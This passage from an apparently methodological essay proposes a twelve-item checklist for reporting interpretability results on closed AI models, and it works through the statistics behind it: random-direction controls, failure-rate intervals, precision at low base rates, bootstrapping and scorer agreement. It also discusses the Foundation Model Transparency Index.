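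It's a single-author preprint on small models, and other experiments may not show such a large gap. But it shows that a paper can truthfully report a comparison with a random direction without ruling out the main alternative. The second point on item 9 therefore requires authors to describe how they built each control.

Simple baselines can score about as well as ordinary autoencoders on some interpretability tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while holding some components at, or close to, random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. They did worse on reconstruction, at 0.79 against 0.85. High scores on the first two tests are therefore weak evidence that trained features are meaningful. The result doesn't show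 that the features are meaningless, because the baselines were only partly random and learned a good deal from the data.

Teams sometimes run the right control and ignore the result. In another project that Bai and colleagues examined, removing the circuit that supposedly explained a behaviour had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. The human reviewer called the justification insufficient, which understates how badly this result undermines the explanation.

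Item 10 is a statement of what varied between measurements. A thousand tokens from ten prompts are closer to ten independent samples than to a thousand, so an interval that treats every token as independent will usually be far too narrow. Ticking a box isn't enough. In his completed conference checklist, for example, Trott answers "Yes" to the question about statistical significance and notes that the paper gives standard errors and confidence intervals where relevant. That may be true, but readers can't tell from his answer whether he repeated the analysis across prompts, training runs or models.

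### Checkability

A company can get full marks on item 11. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), introduced a text readout for Claude, and a LessWrong post on the work announces the release of training code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can use these to find out how often the method produces nonsense, but not whether a particular readout from Claude was right. If a method can't run on an open model, the company can instead publish every prompt and output behind its main claim.

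Item 12 needs only a short paragraph. "We withhold the model's size for commercial reasons, and nobody outside has seen it" is enough for 2. The admission doesn't reassure anyone, but readers then know which gaps are deliberate.

### Why the list is short

CONSORT's 30 items split into 42 entries. Several apply only to random assignment, such as who generated the sequence and who could see it, and most interpretability papers have no equivalent. Others, such as the background and objectives, would appear in any competent paper without a checklist.

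The choice of twelve items is a judgement, and a list of ten or fifteen could be just as good. The list is short mainly because companies would be filling it in voluntarily. McCaslin and colleagues aimed to ask for little more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. They wrote sample answers to their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Twelve answers of that length would fit on a page or two.

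A short checklist will miss some problems. Bai and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that their AI evaluator found more problems without a checklist, because it could look anywhere. They also found yes-or-no questions brittle when the evidence was mixed, so the twelve items here have a middle score.

Wherever possible, the items require a number, because a team that mentioned only two of 45 failures could answer yes to "Did you report failures?" McCaslin and colleagues had the same worry about vague questions, so they ask whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed.

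The most obvious omission is an item requiring weights or training data. Every closed-model paper would score 0 on it, so it couldn't distinguish careful papers from careless ones. Critics could fairly reply that leaving it out makes secrecy look normal. The checklist does accept secrecy as a starting point, and anyone who thinks companies shouldn't publish claims about models that others can't inspect will find it too lenient.

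### Probes and text readouts

Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe gives a score for every input and doesn't try to reconstruct the activations, so items 5 and 6 don't apply. The probe's mistakes belong under item 7, and properties that the team tried and failed to detect belong under item 3. If the team never intervened on the model and claims only a correlation, item 8 doesn't apply either, which leaves nine items and a maximum of 18 points.

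If the paper says that the property "drives" the model's behaviour, item 8 applies again. The authors can then report an intervention, say that they didn't run one, or accept a score of 0.

Item 6 also doesn't apply to most text readouts, because they produce text without reconstructing the activations from it. Natural language autoencoders are an exception. They turn activations into text and then back into activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can report the reconstruction error. Item 5 still applies to all readouts, and a sensible definition of failure would include text too vague to be wrong, such as "this is about language".

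### Two items that didn't make it

The first omission is the numbered list of assumptions that Lin and Liu want, and leaving it out weakens the checklist. None of the twelve items would make researchers ask whether the feature they steer is a basic unit of the model. Nor would any item stop researchers who use probes from calling information unused because removing one direction changed nothing, when the information may be spread across other directions.

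This item is hard to score consistently, and Lin and Liu's coders often disagreed about it. The coders agreed more often in a later check on 20 of the papers (80% agreement, kappa of 0.49), but that still leaves a lot of room for argument about a company's score. If somebody writes a version that independent coders score consistently, it should probably be included in the checklist.

The second rejected item would require teams to train their tool several times and report how many features reappear. Lan and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders can find different features depending on the random seed, the number that sets their starting point. In a table of four families of methods, Lee and colleagues give sparse autoencoders a cross for reproducibility and probes a tick. A deception feature that appears in one training run out of five is much less interesting than one that appears in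 all five, and readers can't tell the two apart if a paper reports only one run.

This is a good experiment, but it doesn't fit well as an item because it would require teams to do something new, while the other items only require them to report what they did. It would also apply only to tools that need training, and it could take a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small model. Even so, they trained most settings once and repeated only one setting three times. Item 10 is a compromise. A team that retrains its tool can report it there, and a team that doesn't must state that it used a single run to get full marks.

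### An invented paper, filled in

In this invented paper, a company claims that a feature in its closed model, M-2, makes the model sabotage code.

| | What the paper says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "M-2, June snapshot, two-thirds of the way through the layers. We claim a causal effect." | 2 |
| 2 | "We fixed the steering test before running it." No dated plan. | 1 |
| 3 | "We searched for features for 12 behaviours." No reasons for dropping the rest. | 1 |
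| 4 | "We show the 20 strongest activations and link to 200 random ones." | 2 |
| 5 | "Some behaviours had no clear feature." | 0 |
| 6 | "The autoencoder explains 70% of the variance." | 1 |
| 7 | "Two engineers graded 300 new samples. The feature was active on 81 of 90 sabotaged samples and 42 of 210 clean ones." | 2 |
| 8 | "At four times the maximum activation, sabotage rose from 2% to 31% (400 trials each). Code that failed to run rose from 5% to 24%." | 2 |
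| 9 | "With a random direction, sabotage was 4%." No further detail. | 1 |
| 10 | "31%, plus or minus 5 points." | 1 |
| 11 | Code, but no open-model version and no raw examples. | 1 |
| 12 | "We don't disclose the model's size." | 1 |

The paper scores 15 out of 24, but some of its highest-scoring answers weaken its claim. The feature is active on a fifth of the clean samples. Steering also breaks a lot of code, so "makes the model worse at programming" might be a better description than "sabotage". If the 400 trials were 40 tasks with ten attempts each, the 5-point margin of error is probably too small.

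The company could gain up to six points without running anything new if it kept records. It would need to explain the exclusions, count and define the failures, describe its controls, say what it repeated, and say why it withheld the model's size and who, if anyone, has seen it. Item 2 would stay at 1 because it's too late to date the plan.

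## Computing the required statistics

Items 3 and 5 to 10 of the checklist require numbers. Most take a line or two of arithmetic, but item 9 requires extra runs of the model. The examples below are hypothetical unless they name a study. Nobody has counted which mistakes are most common in interpretability papers, so the ones to warn about are chosen by judgement.

### Selection

Suppose a meaningless feature has a chance q of looking convincing to the team, and the team examines k such features. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one looks convincing is

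$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With q = 2% and k = 150, the probability of finding at least one convincing feature by luck is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%. The team should expect three by luck (150 × 0.02), so finding one is not evidence of anything. Finding ten would suggest more than luck, because luck alone produces ten or more in only about one in a thousand searches. Similar features tend to look convincing together, which changes both probabilities, but the expected number is still three.

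Nobody knows q in advance, but a team can estimate it by mixing random directions with the real features and giving them all to a colleague who doesn't know which is which.

The usual mistake is to pick the strongest of many results and assess its significance as if it were the only one tested. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, recreates the error with a version of the language model BERT whose weights are all random. Some components of its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

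The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A team that tested 150 features would need a p-value below 0.05/150, or about 0.0003. Readers can apply this correction themselves if the paper reports how many features were tested. For a search through 34 million features, the threshold falls to about one in 700 million, and testing the chosen feature on new prompts is usually easier than meeting it.

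### Failure rate

Suppose a method gives a usable explanation for 50 of 200 prompts. The success rate is 25% and the failure rate is 75%, but another 200 prompts would give slightly different figures. The Wilson interval is a good way to show this uncertainty. For a share p̂ of n attempts, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

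where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19.5% to 31.4%, so the failure rate could be 68.6% to 80.5%.

Many people learn a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n). It gives almost the same answer in this case, but it is misleading when no failures are observed. With no failures in 60 trials, its interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the method is certain never to fail. A better upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures in 60 trials 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives r = 4.9%, so the method could still have a failure rate of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

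Shrinking the denominator is the more damaging mistake. A team might look at its 150 unreadable graphs, decide that 80 of them came from unsuitable prompts, and report 50 successes out of 120, or 42%. The exclusions may be fair if the team wrote the rule for unsuitable prompts before it saw the graphs, but the 42% is close to meaningless if it wrote the rule afterwards.

These intervals cover only the random variation from drawing these 200 prompts from a larger pool of similar ones. They don't correct for any bias in the results if the prompts were unusually easy.

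### Replacement error

Item 6 asks first how much of the activations the tool fails to reproduce. If x is the real activation and x̂ the reconstruction, the unexplained variance is

$$\frac{\text{average of }\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

where x̄ is the average activation. The top line measures how far the reconstruction is from the truth, and the bottom line measures how far a constant guess would be. If these are 15 and 50, the unexplained variance is 30%. Many papers report the explained variance instead, which is 70% here.

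An autoencoder can have high explained variance without finding the right features. In the simplest artificial test that Korznikov and colleagues ran, all 3,200 true features were equally common. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three recovered only three of the features. The fourth type recovered 99.9% of the features. On a real model's activations, newer types with partly random feature directions explained as much variance as a normally trained older type.

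The second point on item 6 requires running the model on the reconstruction. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Researchers compare the model's original loss with its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and with its loss when they ablate the activations, usually by setting them to zero. The recovered loss is

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

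With losses of 2.0 (original), 2.3 (reconstruction) and 8.0 (ablated), it is 5.7/6.0, or 95%.

This score is high mostly because the comparison is so easy. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. If the team replaced the activations with their average instead and the ablated loss was 5.0, the same reconstruction would recover 90%, but it would still increase the model's loss by 0.3. If the team measures loss in the usual natural-log units, this increase means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than before. That much damage may make the model noticeably worse at the behaviour the paper is about.

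The average can also hide rare failures. Suppose one token in 1,000 involves deception, and the reconstruction omits everything the model needs for those tokens, raising their loss from 2.0 to 8.0. The average loss rises by only 0.006, which lowers the recovered loss by a tenth of a percentage point. A paper about deception should therefore report the loss on deceptive passages separately.

Authors can avoid most of this trouble, and prevent confusion over the term "loss recovered", by reporting all three losses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in a way that, read literally, means the share of performance lost, which is 5% in this example.

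Researchers score circuits with a ratio of the same form. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to measure how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. The ratio can exceed 100%, so an average can hide errors. If one circuit scores 80% and another 120%, the average is 100% even though neither circuit matches the model. Mueller and colleagues report two measures because researchers had been using the ratio for two different purposes. One measure is higher for circuits that help the model perform the task. The other measures distance from 100% in either direction, so both of these circuits would be 20 points off.

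### Labels and readouts

A deception feature can fire on most deceptive passages and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose it fires on 90% of deceptive passages (its recall) and 1% of honest ones (its false-positive rate), and one passage in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 passages, it fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 passages it fires on, or about 8%, are deceptive.

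In general, if b is the share of passages that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms (the precision) is

$$\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

Measuring precision on a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest passages is a mistake, because it overstates precision for traffic in which deception is rare. Suppose a feature flags 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of honest ones. With 100 of each, it produces 90 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. If only one passage in 1,000 is deceptive, precision falls to about 8%, and a company that plans to monitor such traffic needs that figure. A paper that gives recall and the false-positive rate lets readers calculate precision for whatever base rate they think is realistic.

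In the invented paper about M-2, the sabotage feature was active on 81 of 90 sabotaged samples and 42 of 210 clean ones, so 66% of the samples that activated it were sabotaged. If one sample in 1,000 were sabotaged and the feature activated at the same rates, that share would be about 0.4%.

Rare behaviours also make recall hard to measure. If a team finds only ten real examples of deception and the feature fires on nine, the team can report 90% recall, but the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

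### Effect size and side effects

For a yes-or-no outcome such as lying, the effect of steering is the share of lies with steering minus the share without it. If these shares are p₁ and p₀, from n₁ and n₀ trials, an approximate 95% interval is

$$(p_1-p_0)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

In the failing outcome of the five-line plan for feature F, steering produced 30 lies on 200 prompts, and the random directions produced four. The gap is 13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 18, and the plan needed 20 to pass. The formula for this interval treats the two sets of trials as independent. Since the plan runs the same prompts under both conditions, a formula for paired data would be better and often gives a narrower interval.

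Suppose that 80 of the 200 answers with F were nonsense, compared with six with the random directions. If the team drops the nonsense answers, F's rate becomes 30 out of 120, or 25%, and the gap grows to 23 points, so the claim now passes. This would be a serious misuse, because it would reward steering hard enough to ruin many of the answers. The plan prevents this by counting nonsense answers in the total. The paper should also report the side effect in the same way as the main effect. Here, nonsense rose by 37 points, nearly three times as much as lying.

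The choice of scale also matters. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between probabilities and logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) can change which parts of a model look most important. Suppose steering raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 5% on one prompt and from 50% to 70% on another. The second effect is larger in percentage points (20 against 4), but the first is about twice as large in log-odds (1.65 against 0.85), a scale closely related to logits. A team should choose the scale before it sees the results, or report results on both.

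Item 8 also requires the strength as applied. "Five times its maximum" is hard to interpret because features have different maximum activations. A team can instead divide the length of the change by the length of the original activation. If these are 40 and 50, the change is 80% as large as the activation, and a reader would expect some damage.

### Controls

To find out whether a feature's effect is unusual, a team can repeat the experiment with B random directions and count how many (c) have an effect at least as strong. The p-value is

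$$p=\frac{1+c}{B+1}$$

With none of 99 random directions as strong, p = 1/100, or 0.01. If three were as strong, it would be 0.04.

The formula adds 1 because the feature itself counts as one of the draws. If the feature is no different from a random direction, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first 1% of the time. Without the added 1, a feature that ranked first would get p = 0, which no finite number of controls can justify. The formula works for any number of controls, but with only nine the p-value can't go below 0.1.

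Teams that search for the strongest feature can easily forget to select their controls the same way. Suppose a team searches 150 meaningless features that behave just like random directions, then compares the strongest with 99 random controls. That feature has a 150/249, or 60%, chance of beating every control, in which case the team would report p = 0.01. For a fair comparison, each control should be the strongest of 150 random directions. If that takes too many runs, the team can choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another.

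A small p-value also depends on what the control leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three probe experiments that show how much this matters. In the first, the team trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But when the team trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the formula above could not distinguish any layer of the real model from the copies.

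The second experiment tested for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. It remains after passing through random layers, so a probe can find it there even if the model's training contributed nothing.

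For the third, the team tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. This time it kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained model did slightly better than the embeddings alone, and by its final layers it clearly beat the random versions. So the model seems to learn something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

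A developer can also choose other controls, such as randomising only a few layers, training a probe on shuffled labels, or using a checkpoint from early in training. Most of these take little compute, and some need only one extra run of the model, but they test different things.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap and colleagues tested what a sparse autoencoder finds in an untrained transformer (the usual design for a language model). They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with the same model before training and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, except that one kept the trained embeddings. In a further noise condition, every token received new random numbers each time it appeared, so no word had a stable meaning.

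They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, wrote a label for each feature. It was then given the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and had to judge which passages were marked correctly. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 50%.

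In the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained model's, although they should have been low if the score measured what a model had learned. Only the noise condition scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models found that such scores did separate trained models from random ones. The control seems to become more important as models get larger, although the largest model here is still small by current standards.

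For instance, the strongest examples for one feature from a random model were "Starkville", a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature was responding only to the letters "Stark", which remain recognisable after passing through random layers. Llama's label made it sound like an abstract concept by describing nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. If p_t is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

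$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. High entropy isn't enough on its own, since features from the noise condition had it too. The random models lacked features that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate label.

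This doesn't mean that features in trained models are meaningless, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. But a label score of 85% is weak evidence if labels on an untrained copy score 83%. Only the developer of a closed model can run this comparison. Most of the compute goes to training a second autoencoder, and the amount could be substantial for a very large model.

### Repetition

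Running more prompts does little good if the new prompts are nearly the same as the old ones. Suppose a team writes 20 templates and paraphrases each one ten times, for 200 prompts. If the model tends to respond in the same way to all ten versions of a template, the team has learned much less than it would from 200 unrelated prompts. The effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

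where k is the number of templates, m the number of paraphrases of each, and ρ the correlation between results from the same template. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 prompts are worth 200/5.5, or about 36 independent ones.

The most common mistake is to calculate the interval as if all 200 runs were independent. For a success rate of 25%, this gives a Wilson interval of 19.5% to 31.4%, while the effective sample of 36 gives about 14% to 41%. Adding paraphrases barely helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample only to 40. Writing 100 templates with two versions each would raise it to about 133 with the same 200 runs.

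A team that doesn't want to estimate ρ can use a bootstrap. It draws 20 templates at random from its list, allowing repeats, and includes all ten paraphrases of each. It repeats the draw and recalculates the result at least a thousand times, then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual prompts instead would again treat paraphrases of the same template as independent.

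Bootstrapping also works for results that aren't percentages, such as circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied it to the indirect-object task and two others in three small open models. They resampled each dataset 100 times and reran the entire circuit search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 30 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%.

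The circuits varied a lot, and they also changed when the prompts were paraphrased or the search settings were changed. Some of this variation came from approximations that researchers use to save time. But even when the team calculated each connection's effect exactly, in GPT-2 small, the effect varied widely between inputs. A circuit from a single run on a single dataset may therefore reflect the dataset as much as the model.

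### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as an estimate, like a poll result. A team would state which questions its explanation should answer (for example, "What happens to the output if we switch off this component?"), which explanations it considered, and how it measured errors. The error of an explanation e is then

$$L(e)=\text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

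where D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation has the smallest error. The difficulty is that several incompatible explanations can tie for first place, and no amount of extra data of the same kind will break the tie.

In the paper's small example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Someone who reports that the network uses A therefore has a perfect score, but cannot tell from that score that the network also uses B.

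A different test, in which a researcher sets one unit's value directly, identifies the correct circuit. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both units. Many researchers prefer the smallest circuit that works, which here would have led them to discard the correct one.

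Such ties also occur in networks that learn their task through training. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two layers of three units each and learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found many circuits that copied its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Nobody can check every candidate in Claude, so it isn't clear how often such ties occur there.

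*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. That seems right, even though such a person may see all this as a call for better methods rather than better statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas rather than test them.

Repeating a search can at least reveal some ties between circuits. Suppose a team reruns its search on 100 resampled datasets and gets a circuit through A 52 times and a circuit through B 48 times. A single run would have found only one of them. The team should report both circuits, with those counts.

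## How to score a paper and test the score

Scoring a paper means finding the numbers it reports and deciding how many points they earn. Careful readers can disagree about both, so scorers should keep a record that other people can retrace. The procedure below borrows heavily from how researchers have scored AI companies. Nobody has tried it on a large set of interpretability papers.

### The procedure

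1. Copy the paper's main claim about the model's internals, word for word, before reading the methods.
2. List every place where the facts might be, including the main text, appendices, interactive figures, code and the model's system card.
3. For each of the twelve items, copy the passage that answers it or note its exact location.
4. Write "not found" only after a search that the record describes.
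5. Score each item 0, 1, 2 or "doesn't apply", with a one-sentence reason.
6. Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 5 without seeing the first person's answers.
7. Settle the disagreements, but keep both original sets of scores.
8. Send the result to the paper's authors and correct any mistakes they find.

Each important claim in a paper should get its own set of scores, because a long paper can support one claim well and another badly. Suppose a company steers with random directions as a control for its Golden Gate Bridge feature but not for its secrecy feature. A scorer who asks whether the paper reports a control would answer yes, which would mislead anyone who cares about secrecy.

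Unlike STREAM, this procedure gives credit for facts in a separate document, such as a system card, if they concern the same experiment. The scorer should note which document they came from, because someone who reads only the paper will miss them.

For step 4, the record for item 9 might read: "Searched all five places for 'random', 'control', 'baseline' and 'shuffled', and read every figure caption." Searching this thoroughly is tedious, but even experts miss a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as the size of their training data. For six of them, the team searched public documents and then compared its findings with an AI agent's. The agent found information the team had overlooked on an average of 13 questions per company.

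Replies from a paper's authors can change its score even more. Wan and colleagues sent every company its provisional scores and gave it a week for an initial response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions, and the average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Some of that increase may have come from facts that companies hadn't published before, and scorers should keep these separate from their own mistakes. If the authors reply "The control is in Appendix F", the scorers missed it and should change the score. If the authors reply "We tried 60 prompts" and that number isn't public, the scorers should leave the published paper's score unchanged and print the reply beside it. The authors can then add the number to the paper and get a new, dated score.

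### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people judge whether five papers meet the minimum for each of the twelve items, which makes 60 yes-or-no judgements.

| | Second scorer: yes | Second scorer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: yes | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| First scorer: no | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

They agree on 45 of the 60, or 75%. That sounds respectable, but two people who paid no attention to the papers would also agree fairly often. The first scorer said yes 65% of the time and the second 60%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 39% of the time (0.65 × 0.60) and both would say no 14% of the time (0.35 × 0.40), so chance agreement is 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 47% they achieved:

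$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.53}{1-0.53}=0.47$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. With only 60 judgements, the 95% interval for this kappa is roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

With a kappa that low, nobody should use the scores to rank papers that are close together. The scorers should first check which items their 15 disagreements concern. If ten of them concern the same two items, the wording of those items is probably to blame. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set a good standard for wording by aiming for indicators that are "concrete, specific, and decidable". The scorers should then test their new wording on papers they haven't scored, because they might agree on the old ones only because they remember arguing about them.

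If rewriting an item doesn't help, they can publish a strict count and a generous one. Here both scorers said yes 30 times, and at least one said yes 45 times, so the share of yes answers is between 50% and 75%. Lin and Liu reported both kinds of count when their coders disagreed. An item that still produces different answers after several rewrites should come off the checklist.

The scorers should calculate kappa from their original answers, because kappa will be 1 once they have settled every disagreement, however much they disagreed at first.

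Kappa can also be very low when nearly every answer is the same, even if the scorers usually agree. Suppose two people check whether 60 papers name the model version. Both say yes for 54 papers, and each says yes for three that the other marks no. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. It's best to also publish the four counts (both yes, both no, and yes from only the first or only the second person) so readers can see when this happens.

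For the full scores of 0, 1 and 2, a weighted kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between 0 and 2 than to one between 1 and 2. One simple version divides the average gap between the two scorers by the average gap expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. If the average gap is 0.2 points and the gap expected by chance is 0.8, the weighted kappa is 0.75.

Wan and colleagues report that their scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Before the companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers said yes 31% of the time, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa would be about 0.75. That's a good result, but the scorers were judging information that a company or the team had already collected. A second person scoring an interpretability paper also has to search for the information, so agreement will probably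 be lower.

### Totals and item profiles

Anyone who publishes a total score should show the twelve item scores beside it, because very different papers can have the same total. A paper could score 18 out of 24 with zeros for its flow count, failure rate and controls, which would leave readers little protection against cherry-picking. Another could score 18 by losing one point on each of six items.

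The company scores have the same problem. Google scored 41 out of 100 on the index and Amazon 39, but Google earned ten points that Amazon didn't, and Amazon earned eight that Google didn't. A reader who cared most about those eight could reasonably reverse the ranking. The order of Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) is more secure, because OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) shows every developer's score on every question, so readers can make these comparisons.

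Publishing the scores behind an average also lets readers catch errors. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. Only the higher figures fit the published average of 40.69.

Inapplicable items can distort a total in either direction. A probe paper that earns 12 of its 18 possible points has a lower total than the invented M-2 paper, which earns 15 of 24, but a higher percentage (67% against 63%). Using percentages corrects for inapplicable items, but it gives authors a reason to argue that difficult items don't apply. A paper with 12 points out of 24 would rise from 50% to 67% if the scorer removed three items on which it had scored 0.

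The scorer should use the paper's claim and method to decide which items apply before looking for the answers. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's questions with some version of "This is proprietary". In an interpretability paper, such a statement would count towards item 12, but the item it was meant to answer would still score 0. When comparing two papers, it's safest to use only the items that apply to both.

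### When candour looks bad

Suppose one company reports that 45 of its 60 attribution graphs were unreadable, while another publishes three readable graphs and doesn't mention how many it drew. If the first company defines "unreadable", it scores 2 for reporting its failure rate, and the second scores 0. But a casual reader will remember that the first company's method fails 75% of the time. The second company's method may be worse, since its failure rate is 0% if it drew only those three graphs, but 95% if it drew 60 and the rest were unreadable.

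Similarly, ten of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclose none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta estimates that training its model produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. A journalist writing about pollution from AI can report a figure for Meta, but not for those ten companies.

Companies that disclose the least may avoid a bad score. Reed and colleagues explain that some developers had published no model report for their flagship models, or too little about their tests to compare usefully with STREAM.

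Part of the remedy is to print the disclosed value beside the score, or "not found" if there isn't one, because readers could mistake a blank cell in a "failure rate" column for a failure rate of zero.

### Comparing scores over time

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) describes the latest change as a decline in disclosure, and some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

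However, much of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Four companies were new in 2025, and they scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The nine companies scored in both years lost only five or six points on average, judging by the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

The questions changed too. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the rest from older ones. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after the initial training. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press article, warns readers to interpret the fall in scores with care because the criteria changed.

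Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Reports prepared by the index team scored about half as much as those prepared by companies. A company can supply facts that outsiders couldn't have found, but the companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. On six questions about things that must be public anyway, such as open weights and terms of use, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

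The twelve-item checklist should have a version number. Anyone who changes an item should rescore the older papers, or compare papers only on the items that stayed the same.

### What the index leaves out

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index's first edition really measured how well companies had documented a commercial product. Introducing the critique, Lambert wrote that transparency means "openness in good faith" and that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies.

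The 2025 results illustrate their point. DeepSeek scored 32 for R1, whose weights anyone can download, while OpenAI scored 35 for o3, which is closed. Only one of the 100 questions is about releasing the weights. Outsiders can check an interpretability claim about R1 but not one about o3, so the ranking is backwards for that purpose. Wan and colleagues do state that transparency and openness are different, and they compare the scores of open and closed developers.

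The twelve-item checklist has the same weakness, so a table of scores should always state whether the model is open.

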